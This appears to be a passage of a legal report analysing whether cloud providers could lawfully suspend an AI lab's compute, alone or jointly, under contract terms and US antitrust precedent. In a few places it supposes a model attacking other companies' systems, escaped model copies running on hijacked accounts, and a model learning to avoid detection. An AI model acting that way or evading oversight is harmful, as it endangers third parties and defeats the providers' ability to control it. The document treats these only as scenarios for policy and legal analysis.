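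AWS updated its public customer agreement in June 2026, and the terms give it a lot of freedom to suspend service. It may do so immediately upon notice if it "reasonably" determines that one of several things has happened:

- The customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, could expose AWS or others to liability, or could be fraudulent.
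- The customer or one of its users has materially breached the agreement.
- The customer has not paid.
- The customer has stopped operating normally or entered bankruptcy or a similar process.

The tracking site ConductAtlas shows that the clause on material breach was still there in a version dated August 2026.

A model that was breaking into other companies' computers would clearly fall under the first item. The terms are less helpful if the provider only fears what a model will be able to do after training. The provider might then have to show that the training itself posed a risk or broke another rule.

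It is harder for AWS to terminate a customer's contract now than it was when Amazon dropped Parler. If AWS has grounds to suspend a customer, it can terminate immediately on those grounds only if the problem cannot be fixed or the customer has not fixed it within 30 days of being suspended. It can also terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so an official's request could be enough under the contract, even without a formal order. To terminate without a particular reason, AWS must give at least 30 days' notice.

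After an ordinary termination, AWS promises that for 30 days it will not delete a customer's files because of the termination. It does not make that promise to a customer it terminates for cause, and a lab's files could include its only copy of a half-trained model.

AWS might owe little in contract damages for a wrongful suspension. Its terms bar customers from recovering lost profits or compensation for the service being unavailable, and cap most other claims at what the customer paid for the affected services over the previous 12 months. A lab that lost $5 billion in profit because of a suspension could therefore recover none of it in contract. If the lab proved that the suspension was part of an illegal agreement between providers, treble damages on the same loss would be $15 billion. AWS might argue that the contract limits that claim too, but the limits do not apply where the law forbids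 them, and courts generally dislike advance waivers of antitrust damages. Some federal emergency laws also give firms a defence to contract claims, but an ordinary suspension would not qualify.

Large customers negotiate their own terms. Law Insider's *Termination by AWS Clause Samples* includes an addendum for a customer that had promised a minimum spend, which sets separate payments if AWS terminates for cause. A lab that has promised Amazon $110 billion could bargain for longer notice, fewer grounds for termination or a higher limit on damages. Amazon may therefore have much weaker rights against such a lab than it had against Parler.

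### A customer with other providers

Law professor Eric Goldman wrote in a post on his blog, *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, that the case showed why a business should never depend on one supplier for something critical. The largest AI labs already spread their work across several compute providers, so suspension by one provider may not stop them.

Other providers could lawfully follow the first one. If Amazon announced that it had suspended a lab and explained why, Google could read the announcement, check its own systems and decide for itself. Microsoft could do the same a day later. But the lab could keep moving its work in the meantime, and Google might decide that nothing was wrong.

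To ensure that all of an AI company's machines stopped on the same evening, Amazon would need a promise from the other compute providers. It could then no longer tell a court, as it did in the Parler case, that it had acted alone. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court noted that concerted action raises greater competitive concerns than one firm's refusal. The Court had considered an express joint refusal four decades earlier in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*.

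## Silver v. New York Stock Exchange: competitors who cut a firm off together

In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a securities dealer in Dallas, without giving him a reason or a hearing. The members competed with one another, and the dealer needed their lines to do business. The US Supreme Court ruled for him in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), which is the closest old precedent for compute providers jointly suspending an AI lab.

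### The dealer who lost his wires

Harold Silver started a firm in 1955 that dealt mainly in municipal bonds. In 1958 he added a second firm to trade company shares "over the counter", meaning directly between dealers and not on an exchange. Dealers in that market learned prices by constantly asking each other, and a private wire let them reach another firm at the flip of a switch. The second firm arranged wires to the trading desks of ten Exchange members. Neither of Silver's firms was a member.

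Members needed the Exchange's permission to have wires to outsiders. The Exchange temporarily approved the wires to Silver in the summer of 1958, then refused the applications in February 1959 without warning him. By early March he had lost the wires and his stock ticker. He telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, and officials told him the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. According to Silver, his newer firm soon closed and his older one shrank badly. He died during the lawsuit, and his widow continued it.

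The Court said that if no other federal regulation had been involved, the disconnection would have been illegal per se. It was a group boycott that took away a service Silver's firms needed to compete.

In a footnote, the Court also rejected two excuses that compute providers might try. The members had never met to discuss Silver, because each had promised on joining to obey the Exchange. The Court held that this was still collective action, so cloud providers that promised today to suspend any customer a joint committee named could not later claim that each had only followed instructions. It also did not matter that the members were still willing to trade with Silver by other means. Providers that shut down a lab's training runs but left its chatbot online could therefore still be taking part in a boycott.

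### Why the missing hearing mattered

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges to regulate their own members, with limited supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Court accepted that this job included making rules about members' wire connections to nonmembers, since a member who dealt with a swindler could harm investors. The Act could therefore justify some boycotts that would otherwise be illegal.

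The Exchange could not justify cutting Silver off, because it had refused to tell him the charges or let him answer them. Keeping the charges secret did not help investors. A firm that knows the accusation can often clear up a mistake, and a record of the reasons helps a court decide whether an exchange was protecting the public or its members. The SEC had no power to review individual decisions like this one, so the Court thought antitrust suits were a suitable check. The Court ruled against the Exchange without deciding whether the Exchange's reasons, most of which came out during the lawsuit, were good.

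The Exchange needed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to excuse its boycott, and the Court held that it could not rely on that Act without treating Silver fairly. The Court did not hold that the Sherman Act itself requires a hearing. Compute providers have no comparable statute, so a fair hearing would not excuse a joint shutdown in the same way.

Justice Potter Stewart dissented. He pointed out that a swindler could now collect treble damages from an exchange that had cut him off without a hearing, even if the exchange could prove the swindle. He would have protected any action an exchange took in good faith to carry out its duty under the 1934 Act. He also thought some cases might require action before a hearing could be held. The majority answered that an exchange could hold a hearing quickly enough to prevent harm to investors. That answer is less convincing for an AI model that is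 already breaking into other companies' systems, because the model could do a lot of damage while the providers arranged a hearing.

The Exchange also worried that disclosing its reasons and sources could expose it and its informants to defamation suits. The Court suggested limiting the hearing to the parties and the necessary witnesses. Compute providers might have another reason to want a closed hearing, since explaining how they caught a model could help the model or its developer avoid detection next time.

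### Boycotts with a respectable reason

*Silver* drew on earlier cases in which competitors had offered respectable reasons for a boycott and lost. One was *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1941. The Guild's 176 dress manufacturers said that rivals were stealing their designs and selling the copies for less. They had no patents or copyrights to enforce, so they refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild sent inspectors into stores and listed uncooperative shops on red cards. Members who sold to those shops risked heavy fines. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because of the Guild's threats.

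Columbia Law School's *A Lost Story of Fashion Week* credits the boycott with cutting the copying of dresses in the $16.75 range by 75 percent. The Guild argued that the boycott protected workers and customers as well as manufacturers, but the FTC declined to hear much of the evidence, and the Supreme Court saw no error in that. The Court held that even if copying had been illegal in every state, competitors could not combine to suppress it by restraining interstate trade. It called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and tribunals. The Guild lost even though its procedures, which included a system of appeals, were far more elaborate than anything Silver was offered.

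Compute providers would be doing something similar if they jointly tested models, listed the ones that failed and cut off their developers. They could point out that their purpose was to prevent harm, while the Guild's was to destroy cheaper competition. *Professional Engineers* (1978) and later cases address whether a court may give weight to safety as a defence.

*Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959) concerned a much smaller victim, a San Francisco appliance store next door to a department store. Klor's alleged that the department store had used its buying power to get ten national manufacturers and their distributors to stop selling to Klor's or to sell to it only on bad terms. The defendants showed that hundreds of other shops sold appliances in the area, some within a few blocks, so the public could still buy them elsewhere. The lower courts thought this made the case a private quarrel.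 The Supreme Court disagreed and said that a boycott was not acceptable merely because its victim was one small merchant. On that reasoning, providers could not excuse the suspension of Anthropic by pointing out that its customers can use OpenAI's models.

The US Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961) has the facts most like a refusal of computing power. An Illinois company made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, which gave a seal of approval to burners that passed its tests, twice failed to approve this one. Two gas utilities allegedly refused to supply gas for it, so hardly anyone would buy it.

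Radiant Burners' complaint (1957) described the utilities as legal monopolies in the places they served, and quoted an Association pamphlet that presented the approval plan as a way to provide safe gas appliances. The company said that its burner was safer than some that had passed the tests, and that competing manufacturers influenced the results. Six burner manufacturers were among the defendants.

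The trial judge dismissed the suit and an appeals court agreed, because the company had not shown harm to the general public. The Supreme Court revived the suit in a short unsigned opinion that relied on *Klor's* and did not discuss safety. The Court decided only that the allegations, if true, would violate Section 1. It did not decide how the law applies when the tests are honest and the product is dangerous. But an AI lab could make many of the same allegations. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft helped decide which models were safe enough to run, their competitors would have good reason to question the results.

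### The retreat in 1985

After these cases, almost any joint refusal to deal looked illegal per se. The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery & Printing* (1985).

Northwest was a cooperative through which about 100 office supply shops bought supplies. Outsiders could buy from it at the same prices, but members shared the profits through a yearly rebate. In 1978 the members voted to expel one shop, Pacific, without notice, an explanation or a hearing. Northwest later said the reason was that Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific believed the members had expelled it because it also ran a wholesale business. Pacific's rebates in 1978 came to about $10,000.

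An appeals court read *Silver* to mean that an expulsion without a hearing was illegal per se. The Supreme Court reversed, explaining that the hearing had mattered in *Silver* only because of the 1934 Act. Where no such statute applies, whether a boycott or expulsion is illegal per se does not depend on whether the procedure was fair.

The Court then described the boycotts it had condemned per se. Competitors had generally joined forces to put another competitor at a disadvantage, either by refusing to deal with it or by getting its suppliers or customers to refuse. They had often cut off something the victim needed in order to compete, and they had frequently held a dominant position in the market. They generally could not plausibly argue that the boycott made the market more efficient and competitive. A boycott need not have all of these features to be illegal per se.

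The Court held that a firm expelled from a buying cooperative like Northwest must show that the cooperative had market power, or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition, before the per se rule could apply. Pacific had not tried to show either, so the rule did not apply.

### Applying the test to Anthropic's providers

Suppose SpaceX, Google and Amazon agree to suspend Anthropic. Together they receive about 90% of what Anthropic pays its four largest providers each year, based on the figures given earlier.

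A court would first check whether the agreement is between competitors. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se boycott rule to one buyer's choice between suppliers, and limited the rule to agreements among direct competitors. SpaceX, Google and Amazon all rent out AI chips, so this limit would not protect an agreement among them. It might protect Amazon if Amazon's only agreement were with the owner of a building where Anthropic keeps leased machines.

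The court would then consider whether the victim also competes with the firms that cut it off. All three providers develop their own AI models, so on this point the case looks like the classic boycotts. The comparison would be weaker if the only participants were specialist clouds with no models to sell, because Anthropic would be their customer but not their rival.

A lab plainly needs computing power to compete, but it is harder to establish whether the providers control enough of it. Receiving nine-tenths of one customer's spending doesn't give them nine-tenths of the market. A café may buy all its milk from one dairy, but the dairy has no market power if five others would deliver tomorrow. Anthropic would have to show how much suitable capacity exists and how much of it the three providers control. For comparison, the Guild's members sold more than 60 percent of women's garments wholesaling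 at $10.75 and above, which the Court called "a commanding position".

Anthropic might find it easier to show the other half of the 1985 threshold, that the providers had exclusive access to something essential. It could argue that in a shortage they held nearly all the chips it could realistically use. The premium it pays for short-term capacity would support this argument. The providers' plan might too, since they would have had little reason to agree on a suspension if they had expected Anthropic to find other machines within a day.

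Finally, the court would ask whether the agreement makes the market work better. Northwest could argue that its shops bought in bulk and needed rules to run the cooperative. Three cloud providers that only agree to stop serving a customer have no joint business of that kind. They might argue that shutting out attackers makes cloud services more reliable for everyone else, but each could protect its own network without a promise from the others.

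### Per se or rule of reason?

Anthropic's best argument for the per se rule would be that the agreement has nearly every feature the Court listed in 1985. Rivals in AI models would be cutting off an essential supply together, with no joint product to justify it. The earlier cases also suggest that good intentions are not enough. The Exchange had a statutory duty to protect investors, the Guild was fighting what it regarded as theft, and the gas association said it wanted safe appliances.

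The providers' best argument would be that judges should reserve the per se rule for conduct that they know will nearly always harm competition. No court has experience with an emergency halt to a dangerous AI model. A cartel normally withholds supply to make more money, whereas these providers would risk about $64 billion a year in payments. If they stopped one workload for three days and left the rest of the lab's service running, the lasting effect on competition might be small. A judge would have to examine the facts to find out, which the per se rule would not allow.

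A short halt to a model that is attacking other companies has a fair chance of being judged under the rule of reason. But an open-ended suspension of a whole lab by companies that sell rival models could easily be illegal per se. Even under the rule of reason, the providers would need to point to a benefit to competition.

Notice and a hearing would matter less than they did in *Silver*, but they could still affect the evidence of motive. In a footnote to the 1985 opinion, the Court said that a pretext for punishing a rival might support an inference of anticompetitive motive. Providers that promptly gave the lab their reasons and considered its reply would be better able to answer a claim of pretext. Designing such a procedure for a model that must be shut down within hours is a separate problem.

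### When a regulatory statute displaces antitrust law

Under implied immunity, a regulatory statute displaces antitrust law even though Congress never wrote an exemption. In *Silver*, the Court said judges should infer this immunity only if necessary to make the regulatory statute work, "and, even then, only to the minimum extent necessary".

The Congressional Research Service's *"Clear Incompatibility" Between Antitrust and Securities Laws Implies Antitrust Immunity*, a 2007 briefing for Congress, describes how the Court later applied this idea. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), brokers had fixed their commissions under rules that the SEC supervised. The Court granted immunity because the brokers would otherwise have faced conflicting standards. In a mutual fund case the same year, it granted immunity even though the SEC had not used its power over the challenged restrictions.

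A 1981 case is more discouraging for compute providers. Blue Cross, a health insurer, refused to include a hospital in its plan because the hospital's construction had apparently violated a local health planning scheme. The refusal followed the policy of a federal health planning law, but the Court still let the antitrust suit go ahead. A cloud company that cut off a lab to advance federal AI policy could expect similar treatment, unless a law provided for such refusals.

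The US Supreme Court took implied immunity further in *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007). Investors had sued ten investment banks over how they sold new shares in several hundred companies, mostly technology companies. The banks had allegedly made customers promise to buy more shares later at higher prices, or to take less attractive shares as well. The Court dismissed the antitrust claims because it found them "clearly incompatible" with securities law. The SEC had the power to supervise these sales, actively used it, and drew fine distinctions between permitted and forbidden practices. The Court feared that judges and juries across the country would draw the lines differently and scare banks away from lawful conduct. The Court also noted that injured investors could still sue under securities law.

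Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because the remedies in the securities statutes were expressly in addition to any others. An article for Competition Policy International criticised the "clearly incompatible" test as new and considerably weaker than the old one, and warned that it would encourage other regulated industries to seek immunity.

Compute providers cannot yet make this argument, because no comparable federal statute requires them to police AI labs or assigns an agency to supervise joint suspensions. As of October 2026, Perez had found no AI-specific power to halt a running system. The June export-control order to Anthropic concerned the lab's own models, so it does not conflict with a rule against boycotts by the lab's suppliers. Voluntary promises to the government would not create implied immunity, which depends on a statute.

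Congress could change this by giving an agency power to approve and review joint suspensions. *Credit Suisse* suggests the providers' case for immunity would be stronger if the agency actually used that power and the suspended lab had another way to seek compensation. But Congress might also include a clause preserving the antitrust laws, as it did in the telecommunications statute at issue in *Trinko*. Such a clause would probably rule out implied immunity. The providers would then need either an express exemption or to persuade a court that the danger from the model could justify their agreement under ordinary antitrust law.

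## Is safety a defence? From Professional Engineers to the coal and advertising cases

Under the rule of reason, competitors have to defend an agreement by showing that it benefits competition, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to count public safety alone as such a benefit. Compute providers that jointly suspended a lab's service would have to show that the suspension helped competition, or persuade a judge that AI differs from every other dangerous product.

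### The engineers who would not bid

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1978. The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of whom were consulting engineers who worked on projects such as bridges, factories and airports. Its code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer based on background and reputation before the two could discuss a fee. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

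The government sued in 1972. The Society replied that competitive bidding was dangerous, because an engineer who won a job with a very low bid would be tempted to skimp on testing and calculation. The trial judge ruled against the Society without deciding whether bidding had ever led to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court agreed that he did not need to decide that question.

The Court explained that the rule of reason, despite its name, considers only how an agreement affects competition, not every reasonable argument for it. By passing the Sherman Act, Congress had already decided that competition generally improves goods and services, including their safety, because buyers can choose among offers. An industry that believes it is an exception must ask Congress for an exemption. The Court called the Society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".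 It added that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act.

The Court did not object to caution by individuals. A client could decide to pay more for a careful engineer, and an engineer could refuse to quote a price before understanding the job. But the engineers could not agree to impose that caution on every client in the country.

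The argument for a joint suspension is uncomfortably close to the Society's. Providers would need an agreement because a lab that Amazon drops can move to Google, so the least careful provider may end up with the business. The engineers made a similar argument about the lowest bidder. Providers could reply that the danger comes from the model, not from competition between clouds. A judge might then ask why each provider could not suspend the lab on its own.

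### Dentists, defence lawyers and college sports

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers. The insurers wanted the X-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would do. The dentists said nobody could judge a patient's needs from X-rays alone, and that insurers who tried might refuse to pay for necessary care.

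The Court declined to treat the agreement as a per se illegal boycott, but the dentists still lost under the rule of reason. They had withheld a service their customers wanted, and they could not point to any benefit to competition. The FTC did not have to define a market, because insurers in two areas had been unable to get the X-rays. Compute providers that escaped the per se rule could lose in the same way, since a lab's inability to buy computing power would be direct evidence of harm.

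The dentists also claimed that the insurers were breaking Indiana law by letting unlicensed staff examine X-rays. The Court answered, as it had in the Fashion Originators' Guild case, that even a real violation would not by itself excuse the dentists' agreement. Matching state policy would not have excused it either, unless the state actively supervised the agreement. Providers therefore could not defend a joint suspension merely by proving that the lab's model violated the law.

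Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990) concerned a boycott whose cause the Court was willing to assume was good. About 100 lawyers in Washington made their living defending people who could not afford a lawyer, at $30 an hour in court and $20 out of court. In September 1983 about 90 percent of them stopped taking new cases. Within ten days, officials believed the city's criminal courts were close to collapse, and the city soon raised the rate to $35.

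The Court assumed that the old rates were unreasonably low, that higher pay had given defendants better lawyers and that only a boycott would have worked. It still found the boycott illegal per se, saying that it was "not our task to pass upon the social utility" of price fixing. The lawyers compared their boycott to one that the First Amendment protected, a nonviolent boycott of white merchants by black residents of a Mississippi county who demanded equal treatment. The Court answered that those residents had sought no special advantage for themselves, whereas the lawyers wanted higher pay.

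A specialist cloud that sells no AI models could argue that it gained nothing from suspending a lab. Google and Amazon, which sell their own, would find that harder to argue. Even the specialist cloud's comparison with the Mississippi boycotters is weak, because they were customers demanding their constitutional rights, while the cloud would be a supplier withholding a product.

The trial lawyers' case still allows competitors to ask the government jointly to restrict somebody's trade, even if they would profit from the restriction. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could therefore sign a joint letter asking the Commerce Department to order a lab to stop. They could not switch the lab off together in the meantime to pressure the Department.

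In *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*, the association that runs American college sports defended its limits on what colleges could give their athletes. It argued that its members were not really businesses and that it served the noncommercial goal of education. The U.S. Supreme Court (2021) answered that it had regularly refused such "special dispensations from the Sherman Act". According to the legal news site SCOTUSblog, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the association was free to take the argument to Congress. Courts did consider the argument that fans value college sports partly because the players are amateurs, since the rule of reason lets courts weigh claims about consumer choice.

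### Where safety rules have survived

Some restrictions with a safety purpose have survived, usually because they were narrow or because they left everybody free to ignore them.

In a footnote to the engineers' case, the Court noted that judges had upheld limits on how a product is sold if the limits protected the public and did not harm competition. Its example was *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), in which a maker of hair products stopped a wholesaler from selling its professional range to the general public. Some of the products could injure untrained users. But one manufacturer's limits on the sale of its own goods are much easier to defend than an agreement among competitors.

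Product standards are a closer comparison, because competitors often write them together. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic pipe. The association rejected the plastic pipe by four votes, and its manufacturer won an antitrust verdict that the Supreme Court upheld. The Court also said that safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested companies from biasing the result. The burner maker in *Radiant Burners* had complained of that kind of bias.

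A standard also carries less legal risk if no one has to follow it. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a manufacturer that had waited a long time for an industry seal of approval on its oil-well equipment. Oil companies could buy the equipment without the seal, so the institute had only given its opinion. By the same logic, compute providers could fund a joint laboratory to test models and publish the results. The legal risk would rise sharply if they promised to cut off every model that failed.

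*Wilk v. American Medical Association* came nearest to accepting safety itself as a defence. For years the association had told doctors that it was unethical to work with chiropractors, who treat patients by manipulating the spine. Chester Wilk and other chiropractors sued in 1976. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Chicago said that the association could defend its boycott as a way to protect patients, but it would have to prove four things:

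- It was genuinely concerned about the scientific basis of patients' care.
- The concern was objectively reasonable.
- The concern was its dominant motive.
- It could not have dealt with the concern in a way that restricted competition less.

The association lost, and the appeals court upheld the result in 1990. The association had not shown that its concern was reasonable throughout the boycott, or that a campaign to educate the public would not have been enough.

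Providers defending a joint suspension could do better than the medical association on some of these points. If a model were attacking hospitals, they could easily prove that their concern was real and reasonable. But their motive would be open to doubt if they sold rival models. They would also have to explain why it was not enough to block the attack, suspend one workload or let each provider decide for itself.

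However, providers could not count on a judge using this test. The Supreme Court has never adopted it, and it binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The appeals court also designed it for doctors and their patients. In the engineers' case, Justice Harry Blackmun wanted to leave open whether a profession could defend a rule by pointing to benefits other than competition, but only one other justice joined him.

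### Is a possible catastrophe different?

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI differs in kind from the products in these cases because its risks are catastrophic and diffuse, and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. He writes about labs that agree to pause their own work, the kind of agreement alleged in *Buist v. Anthropic*, but the argument applies to their suppliers too.

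The reasoning in Professional Engineers is weakest when the people at risk are not the customers. The Court trusted competition to produce safe buildings because the client who chooses an engineer normally wants the building to stay up. Competition between cloud providers gives an AI lab faster chips and lower prices, but it does not protect a hospital in another country that the lab's model might attack, because the hospital is not choosing the provider. Damages would not help much either if the harm could not be undone.

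But a collapsing bridge can also kill strangers, and the Court was aware of such risks, since its list of dangerous products included aircraft parts, which can kill people on the ground. A judge would also have to decide how large a danger must be before the exception applies, and companies would have an incentive to exaggerate the danger. The Court wanted Congress to make such decisions.

Felstead doubts that the argument would reassure a company's lawyers even if it were correct, because they would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute ordering developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy.

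### The coal case

A pending lawsuit involves another harm that falls mostly on third parties, climate change. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the investment managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. The firms hold large blocks of shares in American coal companies. The states, which later numbered 13, alleged that the firms had agreed to use those shares to push the companies into mining less coal. Their evidence included the firms' membership of two climate groups, the Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative and Climate Action 100+.

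Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the federal court for eastern Texas refused to dismiss most of the case in August 2025. He thought the states had described enough circumstantial evidence of an agreement. The investors had joined a climate initiative around the same time and made similar public commitments. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) adds that he relied on how they voted their shares. One of his plus factors was the investors' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change". He also thought the states had plausibly alleged harm, since coal output fell and prices rose in some markets between 2019 and 2022.

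That plus factor should worry compute providers. The three investors' good cause did not excuse them and helped to show that they had agreed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety. If they suspended the same lab in the same week, the lab's lawyers could cite their membership and public statements about AI risk. The providers could answer, as Apple and Google did after removing Parler, that each had its own reason to act.

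The ruling is preliminary. Kernodle had to assume that the states' allegations were true, and he did not decide whether the investors had agreed on anything. Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years it will not urge any company to cut its carbon emissions, or threaten to sell shares to get its way. BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the case. In March, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*, they asked the judge to dismiss claims based on what electricity buyers had paid, arguing that those claims were too remote from coal. The states opposed the request in April.

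### The advertising cases

The defendants have done better in a case about an alleged boycott of the social network X, formerly Twitter. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and loosened its rules on what people could post, many large companies stopped advertising there. X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and companies including Mars and CVS Health in 2024, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). X alleged that they had organised a boycott through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, a now defunct programme meant to keep advertisements away from harmful content.

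Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in March 2026. She found that X had not shown antitrust injury, meaning a loss caused by damage to competition. Losing money because of a boycott was not enough. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm for the defendant Tyson Foods, quotes her as writing that X's only alleged harm was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors". According to MLex's *X Corp. sees US antitrust claims against advertisers dismissed* (2026), she also found that if the boycott was meant to help rival networks, X had not shown that the boycott let them corner the market.

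X appealed. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that Boyle was wrong to require that the plaintiff's competitors take part in the boycott. He says that when firms band together against a trading partner, the partner suffers the harm directly, as the customers did in the cases about engineers, dentists and defence lawyers. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* describes another brief, which supports neither side and asks the appeals court to keep the question of injury separate from whether anyone broke the law.

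Boyle's ruling would protect some compute providers better than others. If it stands, a group of specialist clouds with no AI models of their own could argue that a lab they suspended was in the same position as X. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could not argue this, because they compete with the lab and might pick up its customers. X also lost only advertising revenue, whereas a suspended lab would lose a supply it needs to operate. The ruling did not depend on whether the advertisers had a good reason to avoid harmful content, so it does not support a safety defence.

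The FTC has taken a harder line on advertising boycotts than Boyle did. In June 2025 it said it would let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic for about $13.5 billion, on the condition that Omnicom not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Individual advertisers could still decide where their own advertisements ran. The FTC finalized these terms in an order that September. Omnicom accepted them to get its merger approved, so no court tested the FTC's theory.

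### Putting safety in terms of competition

Providers would have a better chance if they could describe the danger as a threat to the market itself. Courts have been fairly receptive to competitors who say they are fighting fraud.

In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), builders had contracts that let them buy all the cement they needed for a job at a fixed price. Some cheated by ordering more than the job required when the market price went up. The cement makers exchanged details of these contracts and sent people to inspect the building sites. The Supreme Court held that the makers could share information to protect themselves from fraud. They also told each other which customers were behind on their bills, and this was lawful too, since each maker still decided for itself whether to give credit.

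A federal appeals court took a similar approach in *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011). Several finance companies had shared information about a struggling clothing retailer and then restricted its credit. The court held that sharing the information was not illegal in itself and that the retailer's side had not plausibly alleged an agreement to cut it off.

Preventing deception can sometimes support an actual restriction as well. In *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999), a dentists' association had limited how its members could advertise prices and quality. The U.S. Supreme Court thought it plausible that stopping misleading claims would help patients compare dentists, and held that the restrictions deserved a fuller examination than the lower court had given them. The association did not have to prove at that stage that its rules worked.

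These cases would be most useful to compute providers if copies of a model had escaped and were running on hijacked accounts or paying with stolen credit cards. Amazon could tell Google which accounts were involved and how to recognise the copies, and each could close the accounts on its own systems. Neither would be refusing a real customer, because the account holders had never ordered the work. The providers would hardly need an agreement, since each would have its own reason to stop the theft of its computing power.

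A lab that pays its bills isn't stealing, so the providers would need a different argument. If its model were breaking into other cloud customers' systems, the providers could argue that the attack was shutting down businesses and making people afraid to use the cloud, and that stopping it kept the market working. This is a claim about competition, and a court might well listen to it. To answer the objection that each provider could protect its own network by acting alone, they would need evidence such as the lab moving the model from one cloud to the next as each suspended it.

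The argument is weakest for a model that has not harmed anyone yet. If providers halted a training run because they feared the finished model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could not point to a defrauded customer or a disrupted service. They could argue that a catastrophe would also harm markets, but any industry with a sufficiently dangerous product could argue the same, and the Supreme Court rejected that kind of exception in *Professional Engineers*.

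## Bryant v. Microsoft: withheld computing power as an antitrust claim

In October 2025, eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing power had made ChatGPT more expensive and worse. By the end of September 2026, a federal judge in California had dismissed their antitrust claim. The claim still matters to compute providers because, if several of them cut off a lab, its users could bring a similar claim on stronger facts.

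### From fewer chips to a higher price

In Bathaee Dunne's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), the subscribers' lawyers argued that OpenAI cannot serve more users or release a more demanding model without more computing power, because ChatGPT runs every question through large numbers of chips. From 2019, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made Azure its only cloud. The lawyers added that moving would have been hard anyway, because OpenAI's engineers had built the models around Azure's machines and software.

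Microsoft was OpenAI's competitor as well as its supplier. In November 2023 it began charging businesses $30 per person per month for Copilot, its AI assistant for Office, when a basic ChatGPT subscription cost $20.

The lawyers then argued that a restriction on computing power is a restriction on the product made with it. Similarly, a bakery that controls the only flour its competitor can buy can limit how many loaves that competitor bakes without mentioning loaves. The subscribers called the exclusivity clause an agreement between competitors to limit output, and therefore illegal per se. They also argued that it failed the rule of reason because it did nothing for competition.

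The subscribers had paid about $20 a month throughout, so they could not claim that the price had risen. They said they had received slower answers, tighter limits and delayed features for the same money. They argued that without the restriction, OpenAI would have either charged less or delivered more.

The plaintiffs asked for treble damages and the "divestiture or segregation" of Microsoft's generative AI business, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025). They also sought an order barring Microsoft from reimposing the restriction, PYMNTS reported. Microsoft gave up its remaining right of first refusal later that month, which made such an order less urgent.

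The supply contract could itself be the agreement that Section 1 requires, so the subscribers did not need to find a secret conspiracy. A single provider might therefore face a similar claim if a lab had promised to buy computing power only from it. A multi-cloud lab has made no such promise, but if its providers agree to stop supplying it, their agreement closes off its alternatives much as the exclusivity clause did.

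### Did Microsoft cause the shortage?

The subscribers relied heavily on what happened after OpenAI began buying computing power from Google in June 2025. They alleged that OpenAI's token prices immediately fell by as much as 80 percent. (Developers pay for models by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word.) OpenAI also released several new models and features over the following months. Their lawyers called this "a powerful natural experiment".

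It was not a very clean experiment. Other companies had been cutting token prices since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model. The subscribers also paid a monthly fee rather than token prices, and that fee was still about $20 when they sued.

They further alleged that OpenAI had charged 136 to 200 times as much as its competitors during the price war. These are the prices Bathaee Dunne gave for early 2025, some of them from a YouTube video by the programmer Theo Browne:

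| Model | Developer | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 Pro | OpenAI | $150 | $600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | $3 | $15 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | $1.10 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | $0.55 | $2.19 |
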